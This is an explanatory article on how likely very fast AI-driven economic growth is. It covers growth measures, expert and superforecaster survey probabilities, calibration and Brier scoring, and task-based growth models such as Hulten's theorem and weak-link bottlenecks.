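# How likely is very fast AI-driven economic growth? How forecasters set the probabilities and how they are checked

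## What is a high-growth AI scenario, and what makes its probability well calibrated?

A high-growth AI scenario is a future in which artificial intelligence (AI) lifts economic growth well above its recent rate, which in the United States is about 2 to 2.5 percent a year. Opinions on the size of the increase range from almost nothing to several times today's rate. The economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) presents his estimate alongside far larger ones. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, holds that AI could push growth to 10 or 15 percent a year, according to *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). Economists reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates about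 ten times today's or higher, and often set the threshold at 15 or 30 percent a year.

Nobody knows which of these futures will come, so careful forecasters state probabilities. But "a 10 percent chance of 5 percent growth" is ambiguous unless forecasters specify what would grow, in which country, by when, and for how many years. Readers also need to know what it would mean for the 10 percent to be correct.

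### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Statisticians remove the effect of rising prices to get real GDP, which goes up only when the country produces more. US real GDP grew by 2.8 percent in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Domestic Product* series.

News reports usually give quarterly growth at an annual rate, meaning the growth that would follow if the quarter's pace lasted a full year. These rates vary a lot from quarter to quarter. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reported 4.3 percent for the third quarter of 2026, compared with 0.2 percent three quarters earlier. At a 4.3 percent annual rate, output rose by about 1.1 percent in three months, which is far less than it would rise in a decade of growth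 above 4 percent.

GDP per person is total GDP divided by the population, so its growth is a closer measure of how much richer people are getting. In the 1960s, US GDP grew by 4.27 percent a year and GDP per person by 2.96 percent, according to official data compiled in *U.S. Economic Growth* (Motahar, 2025). From 2007 to 2025, the rates were 1.92 and 1.21 percent. Because the population now grows more slowly, 4 percent GDP growth today would raise GDP per person faster than it did in the 1960s.

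Labour productivity is output per hour worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) puts its growth in US businesses outside farming at 2.1 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 percent a year of the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019, and equal to the average since 1947.

Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Statisticians divide an index of output by an index of labour and capital combined, and credit the remaining growth to better technology, better organisation and the like. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026) reports that output in the private nonfarm business sector rose by 2.6 percent in 2025 and combined inputs by 1.7 percent, which left 0.8 percent for TFP after rounding. Labour productivity rose by 2.2 percent that year, according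 to the Bureau's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series. The 1.4-point difference between TFP and labour productivity growth came from more capital per hour of work and from changes in who was working.

That difference matters for AI because a company that fills a data centre with new chips adds to the capital stock, so output per hour can rise while TFP hardly moves. The difference also means that Acemoglu's 0.07 points, which refer to TFP, can't be compared directly with Amodei's 10 to 15 percent, which refers to GDP.

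None of these measures captures everything people value. Moll and Imas note that GDP may miss part of what AI does for human welfare. Forecasters mostly accept this and still forecast the published number, because they can use it to settle disagreements. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), for instance, defines output as what statistical agencies measure, under conditions at least as good as those in today's leading economies.

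### Levels before rates

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. The economists Moll and Imas recommend first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. If GDP doubles in that time, the yearly rate g satisfies (1 + g)¹⁵ = 2, so g is 4.7 percent. If GDP grows tenfold, g is 16.6 percent, and another 15 years at that rate would make the economy a hundred times its present size. At 2 percent, 15 years add about 35 percent. Moll and Imas expect that people who start with the level would arrive at much lower growth rates than people who name a rate directly. The exercise shows that growth of 4 or 5 percent a year is a very large change, even though it sounds like a mild improvement. Moll and Imas call that range a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They think double-digit growth in that time is extremely unlikely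 because too many conditions would have to hold at once.

The later growth speeds up, the faster it has to be to reach a given GDP by 2041. Suppose growth stays at 2 percent a year for the first five of the 15 years. GDP would then have to grow by 6.1 percent a year for the remaining ten to double, or by almost 25 percent a year to reach ten times its starting level.

The table compares each of five common thresholds with the closest period in American history. The growth rates in the last column are calculated from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's annual GDP levels, which go back to 1929, except for the 1951–1973 average, which comes from Karger and colleagues.

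| Growth per year | GDP doubles in | GDP after 15 years | Closest US parallel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 20 years | 1.7 times | 1947–2007, average 3.5%; the post-war boom of 1951–1973 was faster, at 4.06% |
| 5% | 14 years | 2.1 times | 1960–1966, average 5.3% |
| 10% | 7 years | 4.2 times | 1933–1937, average 9.4%, recovering from the Depression |
| 15% | 5 years | 8.1 times | 1940–1943, average 17.9%, mobilising for war |
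| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | None; the best single year was 1942, at 18.9% |

Most older Americans have lived in an economy like the one in the 3.5 percent row. Growth of about 5 percent a year lasted for six years in the 1960s, but not for fifteen. The historical parallels for 10 and 15 percent are weaker than they look. Output in 1937 was only about 5 percent above its 1929 level, so four years of very fast growth had mostly put idle people and factories back to work. The war boom raised output to new highs, but GDP then shrank by more than 13 percent between 1944 and 1947 as the country demobilised.

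Rebounds of this kind can count as high growth if a forecast is carelessly worded. Erdil and Besiroglu avoid this by counting growth as explosive only when the world's output in some year exceeds 130 percent of its highest level in any earlier year. US output in 1936 was 12.9 percent higher than in 1935 but only 0.3 percent higher than at its earlier peak in 1929, and a rule of this form would count only the 0.3 percent. Because of the pandemic, the choice of starting year also changes recent growth rates, though by less. US GDP grew by 2.4 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, but by 3.6 percent a year from the trough of 2020 to 2024.

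The forecasts also cover different regions. Most of those for 3.5 or 5 percent concern the United States, while Erdil and Besiroglu's 30 percent concerns the whole world. The researcher Tom Davidson also uses the 30 percent line for world output in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, his report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He observes that GDP per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900 and shows no sign of speeding up.

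### Scenarios and forecasts

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, published in September 2026, describes three scenarios for the American economy in 2030. AI matters about as much as the internet did in the modest scenario and more than the railways did in the substantial one, while the extreme scenario has no precedent. GDP in 2030 is 1.6 percent larger than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent larger in the substantial one and 32 percent larger in the extreme one, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

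Those percentages are levels, not annual growth rates. Spread evenly over four years, a gain of 32 percent comes to about 7 extra points of growth a year. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports growth of 15 percent a year in the extreme scenario. Four years at that rate would enlarge the economy by 75 percent, far more than in the scenario, so growth can reach 15 percent only towards the end of the four years.

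Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not say which of the three futures was most likely. Each is a scenario in the strict sense, a description of how things could go and what would follow, with no probability attached. Such scenarios are useful for planning. But if GDP in 2030 turns out 2 percent larger because of AI, that would not prove Anthropic wrong, because the company never claimed that the extreme scenario would happen.

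A forecast makes a claim that events can count against. An unconditional forecast takes everything into account, including uncertainty about how AI will develop, while a conditional forecast covers only what would happen if a stated condition were met. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds. They wrote three scenarios for what AI systems can do by 2030, asked people how likely each one was, and then asked about growth, first overall and then within each scenario. A forecaster's answers to these questions must be consistent. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20 percent chance, and thinks that US growth above 5 percent has a 30 percent chance if progress is rapid and a 2 percent chance if it is not. The unconditional probability of growth above 5 percent is then 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02, or 7.6 percent. A headline could accurately report either the conditional 30 percent or the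 unconditional 7.6 percent as this forecaster's view.

Careful readers also confuse conditional and unconditional probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that the odds of widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth by the end of the century are about even. Karger and colleagues summarise that estimate as a roughly 50 percent chance *if* someone develops AI that can broadly substitute for human labour. The second claim is considerably weaker for anyone who doubts that such AI will arrive by 2100.

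### Calibration and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. Events they give a 20 percent chance happen about one time in five, and events they give a 70 percent chance happen about seven times in ten. A single event cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. If an event they gave a 20 percent chance happens, their probability may have been wrong, or it may have been right and the less likely outcome occurred.

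Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts very useful. In a town where it rains on a tenth of all days, a weather forecaster who announces a 10 percent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. A good forecaster also discriminates, giving high probabilities to the days when it rains and low ones to the rest.

The usual way to score both at once is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

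Take ten comparable events, of which one happens. Ana gave each of them 5 percent and Ben gave each of them 25 percent.

- Ana's nine non-events cost her 0.05² = 0.0025 each, and the event that happened costs her 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 0.925 and her Brier score 0.0925.
- Ben's nine non-events cost him 0.25² = 0.0625 each, and the event that happened costs him 0.75² = 0.5625. The total is 1.125 and his Brier score 0.1125.

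Ana scores better than Ben because her forecast was 5 percentage points from the actual frequency of 10 percent, while his was 15 points away. Someone who had said 10 percent every time would have scored 0.09, the best possible score for anyone who gives all ten events the same probability. Doing better requires judging which events are more likely. For example, a forecaster who gave 50 percent to two of the events, including the one that happened, and zero to the other eight would score 0.05.

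If two of the ten events had happened instead of one, Ben would have beaten Ana, with a score of 0.1625 to her 0.1825. Ten events are too few to distinguish 5 percent from 25 percent with any confidence. Even if Ben's number were exactly right and the events were independent, there would be about a 19 percent chance that exactly one of the ten would happen.

### When there is only one event

An AI-driven boom by 2035 or 2050 will either happen or not, so a forecaster who gives it a probability today will wait a decade or more for a single outcome to check it against.

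Suppose Ana gives a 5 percent probability to US growth above some threshold by 2035, Ben gives 25 percent, and the boom never comes. Ana gets the better score, but both thought a boom unlikely, so an observer who had found the two numbers equally credible beforehand should now favour Ana's by only 56 to 44. If the boom did come, the observer should favour Ben's by 83 to 17. That is stronger evidence, but it still leaves a one in six chance that Ana's number was the better one and something improbable happened.

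Counting several countries separately does not provide the cases needed to check calibration. AI good enough to double growth in the United States would probably reach Germany and Japan within a few years, so ten countries would count as far fewer than ten independent trials.

Forecasters can also use a base rate, which is how often something of the same kind has happened before. Between 1929 and 2024, US GDP grew by more than 10 percent in five years out of 95, which suggests a base rate of about 5 percent a year. All five years fell in the recovery from the Depression or in the Second World War. Excluding them gives a base rate of zero, which is no better as a guide to a technology that may be without precedent. Forecasters must first judge which past years resemble a future with much more capable AI, which they cannot determine from the historical record, and much of the final probability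 depends on that judgment.

Forecasters can immediately check whether their probabilities are coherent. The probability of at least 30 percent growth must not exceed the probability of at least 15 percent growth over the same period, and the probabilities of scenarios that cover every possibility must add up to one. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind on each participant's answers, compared the conditional forecasts with the unconditional ones, and followed up with people whose numbers were inconsistent. Such checks detect only inconsistency, so Ana and Ben would both pass.

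## What probabilities have economists, AI experts and superforecasters given?

The most comprehensive set of AI growth forecasts comes from the survey whose consistency checks appear above. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues gave the same long questionnaire to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The median forecast in every group was for US growth to average about 2.5 percent a year for the rest of this decade, close to its recent pace. The answers also give probabilities for much faster growth, though working them out takes some arithmetic and considerable caution.

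### Who took part and what they forecast

Of the AI experts, 27 worked at companies that build or apply advanced AI and 25 worked on AI policy, mostly at think tanks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Most of those in the survey had finished in the top 2 percent of a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the questionnaire. The organisers paid them for their time and offered prizes for the best written reasoning, but not for accuracy.

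Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them, about 3 percent, finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, and the results changed little. But economists willing to spend a working day on AI forecasts may think differently about AI from those who declined, and reweighting can't correct for that.

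The survey's three scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario it does almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Robots wash dishes as fast as people do, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
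- In the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It compresses years of research into months or days, writes books of prize-winning quality, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI matched humans on cost and reliability. The descriptions covered what AI could do, and participants had to judge how widely people would use it. They then divided 100 percent among the three descriptions according to how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each one the closest match. If AI stalled, the outcome would therefore count as slow, and if AI went far beyond human abilities, it would count as rapid.

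On average, the economists gave slow progress a probability of 38.6 percent, moderate progress 47.4 percent and rapid progress 14.0 percent. The other groups' averages were close to these, but individuals within each group differed more. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more.

Economists and AI experts may have come to see rapid progress as more likely while the survey was running. In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group that answers forecasting questions every month, took a shortened version of the questionnaire. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey, and its median AI expert gave it 23 percent, compared with 15 percent. Some of the increase could be because the panel consists of different people.

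The economists expected somewhat more growth than most other forecasts did. Karger and colleagues compared their 2.5 percent forecast for 2025–2029 with nine forecasts from government agencies, international bodies and private firms, eight of which lay between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. For 2045–2049 the economists again expected 2.5 percent, while the two other long-range forecasts in the comparison were 1.3 and 1.6 percent. In their written comments, the economists mostly cited slow adoption, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips as reasons not to expect more growth.

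If AI progress is rapid, the economists' median forecast for annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 rises to 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues note that the last ten-year period in which the United States grew faster than that was 1992–2001. On this path the economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050, a quarter larger than the $43.7 trillion implied by the economists' overall forecast. The GDP figure understates the effect the economists expect AI to have on productivity, because they forecast that output per hour would grow by 4.0 percent a year while the share of adults who work or look for work would fall from 62.6 percent to 55 percent.

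The table gives each group's average probability of rapid progress by 2030 and its median growth forecasts for 2045–2049. It also gives the probabilities of growth above 10 percent a year that Karger and colleagues derived from each group's answers.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress | Growth, overall | Growth if progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10% if progress is rapid | Chance of growth above 10%, overall |
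| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 10.4% | 1.4% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 7.4% | 0.8% |

Every group puts the overall chance of average growth above 10 percent in 2025–2029 at practically zero. Growth was only 2.1 percent in 2025, so it would have to average about 12 percent over the remaining four years.

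### How likely is growth above 10 percent?

The median forecasts in the table give very little information about how likely forecasters think very fast growth is. If a forecaster gives a 14 percent chance to growth of 20 percent and an 86 percent chance to growth of 2 percent, her median forecast is 2 percent. It would still be 2 percent if she raised the chance of 20 percent growth to 49 percent.

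Medians also can't be combined across scenarios. If this forecaster weighted each scenario's median by its probability, she would get 0.14 × 20 + 0.86 × 2, or about 4.5 percent. That is her average forecast, not her median, and she thinks growth of 4.5 percent will not happen. The error is hard to see in the survey because weighting the economists' medians for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios (2.0, 2.8 and 3.5 percent) gives 2.6 percent, almost the same as their stated 2.5. This agreement is some reassurance about their central expectations, but it isn't evidence about the chance of a boom.

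Karger and colleagues calculated probabilities, which can be combined correctly across forecasters, from the 10th percentile, median and 90th percentile that each participant gave. A 90th percentile of 7 percent means the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent. The team fitted a bell-shaped normal curve to each person's three numbers, then averaged the curves within each group so that a few people with extreme views still affect the result. In the economists' averaged curve for the rapid scenario, the 90th percentile for 2045–2049 is 8.43 percent.

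This gives a 10 percent chance of growth above about 8.4 percent if progress is rapid. The economists give rapid progress a 14 percent chance, so the rapid scenario adds 0.14 × 0.10 = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, to the overall chance of such growth. It adds 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.007, or 0.7 points, to the overall chance of growth above 10 percent.

The result is low mainly because economists think growth above 10 percent is unlikely even if AI progress is rapid. If they became certain of rapid progress and changed nothing else, they would still put the chance of such growth at only 5 percent. To reach an overall chance of 5 percent while keeping rapid progress at 14 percent, they would have to believe that rapid progress brings such growth more than a third of the time.

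Slow and moderate progress could also add to the total, perhaps more than their names suggest, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and the growth forecasts are for 15 to 20 years later. AI that has made only moderate progress by 2030 could match the rapid scenario by 2035 and still have a decade to change the economy. The AI experts seem to have allowed for this, since their median growth forecast for 2045–2049 after moderate progress is 4.0 percent, and a quarter of them gave 6 percent or more.

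The overall probabilities in the table's last column are probably too low. The overall chance of a boom can't be smaller than the chance of a boom through rapid progress, which is the chance of rapid progress multiplied by the chance of a boom if that progress happens. For AI experts, this product is 1.7 percent (16.1 percent times 10.4 percent), but the table shows an overall chance of 1.4 percent. The overall chance is also smaller than the product for superforecasters (0.4 percent, compared with 0.7) and the public (0.8 percent, compared with 1.3), but not for economists.

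The fitted curve is a likely cause. Participants gave three percentiles and did not state a probability for growth above 10 percent. For most participants, 10 percent was above the highest of the three, so the probability depends on the shape of the curve. If someone expects ordinary growth but sees a small chance of a boom, their distribution has a long upper tail, which a normal curve understates because it is symmetric and has thin tails.

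In the raw answers, about a quarter of the AI experts gave an overall 90th percentile for 2045–2049 of 10 percent growth or higher, which means each saw at least a one in ten chance of such growth. If all the experts count equally, the answers from this group alone add about 2.5 percentage points to the average probability, more than the published total of 1.4. For the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a median growth forecast of 10 percent or more.

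People also tend to give overall ranges that are too narrow for their own scenarios. For growth in 2045–2049, about 16 percent of the economists' overall forecasts and 40 percent of the public's could not be reconciled with the width of their forecasts under rapid progress, whatever they predicted for the other scenarios. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the fitted curves may cause some of these failures. They also warn that averaging curves is not the best way to get an accurate forecast, because the average can be badly calibrated even when the individual forecasters are well calibrated.

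Even with these caveats, a fair reading is that the economists and superforecasters see around a 1 percent chance of sustained growth above 10 percent in the late 2040s, and that the AI experts as a group see at least a 2 or 3 percent chance. These figures cover one five-year window in one country, so a boom that began in 2035 and ended in 2043 would not count.

### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

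Published forecasts differ much more than the survey's medians. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates made since March 2023 of how much AI will add to annual growth. Ten, mostly from economists at universities, banks and international organisations, are at or below 1.5 percentage points, and the lowest is Acemoglu's 0.07. Two, from the Bank for International Settlements and from a team that includes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, are between 2.5 and 3 points. The two highest are 18 points, from the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from a model by the research group Epoch AI.

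The 14 estimates in the list are not directly comparable. Some are for TFP and others for labour productivity or GDP, and two of the low ones are for Europe. More importantly, several are conditional. Goldman Sachs expects its 1.5 points in the ten years after most businesses have adopted AI. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent is what their simulation produces if AI can do all human work within 20 years. Epoch's 30 percent comes from running its model on default settings, and the model's lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years.

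 Cunningham quotes Erdil as adding that his own timeline for such growth is longer. None of the 14 estimates has a probability attached.

Cunningham has also compared economists with people inside the AI industry, who forecast much faster growth, and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, they would mostly agree about growth if they agreed about what AI will be able to do. The published models lend this some support. Acemoglu assumes that AI will affect 4.6 percent of work tasks within ten years, while in Epoch's model AI automates most tasks within two decades.

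Karger and colleagues tested the claim on their participants and reached the opposite conclusion. They took the variance of each group's forecasts, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, and divided it into four parts. For the economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029, the shares are:

- 78.7 percent from each person's uncertainty about growth within a given scenario
- 16.1 percent from disagreement between people about growth within a given scenario
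- 4.9 percent from each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen
- 0.3 percent from disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are

Most of the spread in economists' forecasts is uncertainty that would remain even if they all agreed. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about fifty times as much of the spread as disagreement about AI progress. The AI experts' forecasts for 2045–2049 show the same pattern, with shares of 31.1 percent for economic effects and 0.4 percent for AI progress.

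The method could have produced a result that supported Cunningham's view. Karger and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40 percent chance and expects it to bring 8 percent growth, while another gives it a 10 percent chance and expects 6 percent growth. In this example, disagreement about AI progress accounts for 11 percent of the variance, and disagreement about its effects accounts for only 3 percent.

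In the actual survey, differing views on AI progress explain only a tiny share of the disagreement about growth, largely because participants agree that even very capable AI would raise growth only modestly. Among economists, the lower-quartile probability of rapid progress is 6.7 percent and the upper-quartile probability is 20 percent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that difference changes a person's expected growth rate by 0.13 points. If everyone believed that rapid progress adds 18 points, the same difference would change it by 2.4 points, and views on AI progress would explain a large share of the disagreement.

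The calculation also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This includes disputes over whether progress will be slow or moderate, because the calculation merges those two scenarios, and disputes over how AI will develop after 2030. Karger and colleagues note that two people may both expect rapid progress but imagine very different machines. They think this had little effect, because the written answers suggest that most people read the scenarios in similar ways. They also limited growth forecasts to 10 percent in the analysis to stop outliers from dominating, but the public argument between economists and AI companies is about such outliers.

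The survey therefore shows that economists who agree about AI in 2030 can still disagree about growth. But it can't show that Cunningham is wrong about the people he had in mind, because it included hardly any of them. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their participants may not represent the people in the industry with the most extreme beliefs. They also suspect that displaying past growth rates prominently in the questionnaire may have drawn answers towards the historical average.

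Economists on the February panel gave rapid progress twice the probability that economists in the main survey did, but both groups' median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was 2.5 percent. For 2045–2049, the panel's median was 3.0 percent and the main survey's was 2.5 percent. The comparison is rough, but the small difference in growth forecasts is consistent with most people basing those forecasts on something other than their view of AI.

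### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes an earlier tournament for superforecasters and specialists in threats to humanity, including AI. The institute held it from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. One question was whether explosive growth would occur, meaning that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in any single year before 2100. Rebounds from a slump did not count, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition.

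Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the median superforecaster began at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent. Over months of discussion, participants read one another's arguments and were rewarded for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the AI experts' was still 25 percent, which widened the gap from fivefold to tenfold.

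The superforecasters' 2.5 percent is consistent with the 0.4 percent in the later survey. The first was the probability of exceptional growth in at least one year out of almost eighty, while the second was for average growth over five particular years.

The AI experts' estimate of 25 percent deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it appears to rest on the answers of only five AI specialists. When 23 specialists answered the question in a survey after the tournament, their median was 5 percent, close to the median of 3 percent among 78 superforecasters.

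The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 participants, a mix of generalist forecasters and specialists, chosen because they disagreed. According to Asterisk Magazine, they spent between 20 and 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge. The project is only indirect evidence about growth because it dealt with the risk that AI poses to humanity, but it does make haste a less likely explanation for the tournament's result.

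### Do starting beliefs explain the gap?

Asterisk Magazine attributes these failures to weak arguments on both sides. A growth model can produce a boom under one set of assumptions and business as usual under another, but it can't show which assumptions are right. Weak evidence should change people's minds only a little, so they end up near where they started. Their starting views differ because they come from a lifetime of evidence, most of it unrelated to AI. An economist has seen growth stay near 2 percent through one celebrated invention after another, while someone else may have spent ten years watching AI systems exceed expectations.

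The superforecasters' median probability of explosive growth fell from 5 to 2.5 percent during the tournament. Their odds went from 1 to 19 to 1 to 39, so they treated what they had heard as evidence that roughly halves the odds. If the AI experts had read the same evidence in the same way, their median would have fallen from 25 percent to about 14 percent, but it stayed at 25. Different starting beliefs alone would not produce this, because people who agree on what the evidence means should move in the same direction wherever they start. The groups must also have judged the arguments differently, unless the shift in medians came only from which participants happened to update their answers.

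The tournament's organisers have favoured a less flattering explanation, which is that people look for reasons to keep their views, and do so more freely when no outcome can prove them wrong for decades. That fits the experts' unwillingness to change their forecasts at least as well. It would also apply to the superforecasters, who revised their forecasts further away from the experts'.

Comparing people's overall forecasts with their forecasts of the underlying factors gives better support for the magazine's view. *Direct Approach* is an Epoch AI model that uses trends in computing and investment to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaces some of the model's default inputs with the tournament participants' forecasts. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gave a 53 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, compared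 with the 3.75 percent they had given when asked directly. With the experts' inputs, it gave 65 percent, compared with their direct forecast of 16 percent.

So the two groups reached very different conclusions from fairly similar inputs, and both rejected the results the model produced from their own inputs. Something outside the model was determining their answers, perhaps a starting belief that transformations are rare, or a reasonable distrust of a model whose remaining assumptions came from Epoch.

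The 2025–26 survey supports the argument that starting beliefs matter most, but it does not show two opposed camps. Karger and colleagues found that economists' written reasons reflected their views of economics and institutions more than the particular AI scenario. Economists and AI experts differed by half a percentage point in their overall forecasts for the late 2040s. The AI experts differed much more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers running from 2.1 to 5.5 percent. The magazine drew its two camps largely from published forecasts, and people who publish forecasts tend to have strong views.

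AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) is more hopeful. It traces the range of published forecasts, from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year, to three assumptions, and argues that each leads to predictions people can already test. If that is right, new data can strengthen arguments that are now weak, and forecasters who disagree widely should begin to converge.

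For now, a forecaster's professional group is a poor guide to whose starting belief to trust, because no group has a record of forecasting growth twenty or eighty years ahead. Superforecasters have the best claim to general accuracy, but that rests on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics. AI experts know the technology better, and economists know how slowly earlier technologies affected output.

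## How do growth models get from AI capability to a growth rate?

Growth models turn a forecast about AI capability, such as AI soon doing half of all office work, into an estimate of its effect on GDP. Their results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The simplest models add up the savings on the tasks that AI takes over. Bottleneck models also account for the tasks AI can't do, which limit the gains from automating the rest. In feedback models, AI speeds up research and the production of more AI, so growth can build on itself.

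### Adding up the savings

Suppose reviewing contracts takes up 1 percent of GDP and AI makes it 30 percent cheaper. The economy can then produce everything it did before with 0.3 percent fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.3 percent. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, extends this to the whole economy. The TFP gain is roughly the affected tasks' share of GDP times the average cost saving on them.

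Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) and concluded that TFP would rise by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Aghion and Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) and got a gain about ten times as large. The formula includes labour's share of a task's cost because AI saves only labour costs. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out both calculations.

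| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks that are profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

Acemoglu's result is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535, or 0.66 percent. None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs differs from his by more than a factor of three, but the differences all raise their estimate, and they multiply. Exposure matters most. If Acemoglu used their 60 percent instead of his 20 percent and changed nothing else, his estimate would triple to 2 percent.

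AI Frontiers attributes Acemoglu's caution to a distinction between easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks, such as computing a tax return, have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Hard tasks, such as diagnosing a cough or teaching a class, depend on context, and it may not be obvious afterwards whether they were done well. Acemoglu expects AI to contribute little to hard tasks within the decade. Someone who thinks that difficulty varies continuously, and that AI is steadily becoming able to do harder tasks, will choose a much higher exposure figure.

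Other estimates in this range are closer to the 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year that Aghion and Bunel get from the formula. Their other method, which treats AI like earlier technological revolutions, gives 0.8 to 1.3 points. Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026), in *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, projected gains separately for 65 US industries and estimated an overall gain of up to 0.9 points a year.

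This formula does not easily produce explosive growth. Even if AI were worth using on every task in the economy, a 40 percent saving on labour costs would raise TFP by 0.40 × 0.57, or 23 percent. Spread over ten years, that adds about 2 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and the extra investment it attracted might bring the effect on GDP growth to 3 or 4 points. Larger effects require AI to make tasks many times cheaper. But Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, and for changes that large, how tasks depend on one another matters a great deal.

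### When the slowest tasks set the limit

A hospital with instant, perfect diagnoses still needs nurses and operating theatres. Economists call tasks complements when more of one is a poor replacement for another, and they measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Tasks are complements when σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks "weak links" and write total output as

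Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i. With σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1 / (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + …). Take an economy with ten tasks and an output of 10 in each, which makes total output 1. Now let AI supply unlimited amounts of some of the tasks, while the others stay as they were:

- With one task automated, output rises to 1.11.
- With five, it rises to 2.
- With nine, it rises to 10, the output of the one task that people still do.
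- With all ten, nothing limits output any more.

Automating the first half of the economy only doubles output, and most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks. Jones therefore argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth can't speed up much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links, the tasks that limit total output.

The same formula can also support very fast growth. The example assumed that workers whose tasks AI took over did nothing else. If they all moved to the tenth task, its output would rise tenfold, and total output would reach 100 instead of 10. Erdil and Besiroglu derive that, in general, if a fraction f of tasks remains with people and everyone moves to them, output grows by a factor of (1/f)^(1/(1−σ)). They consider this the weakest of their three arguments for explosive growth, partly because it treats AI's output on automated tasks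 as unlimited.

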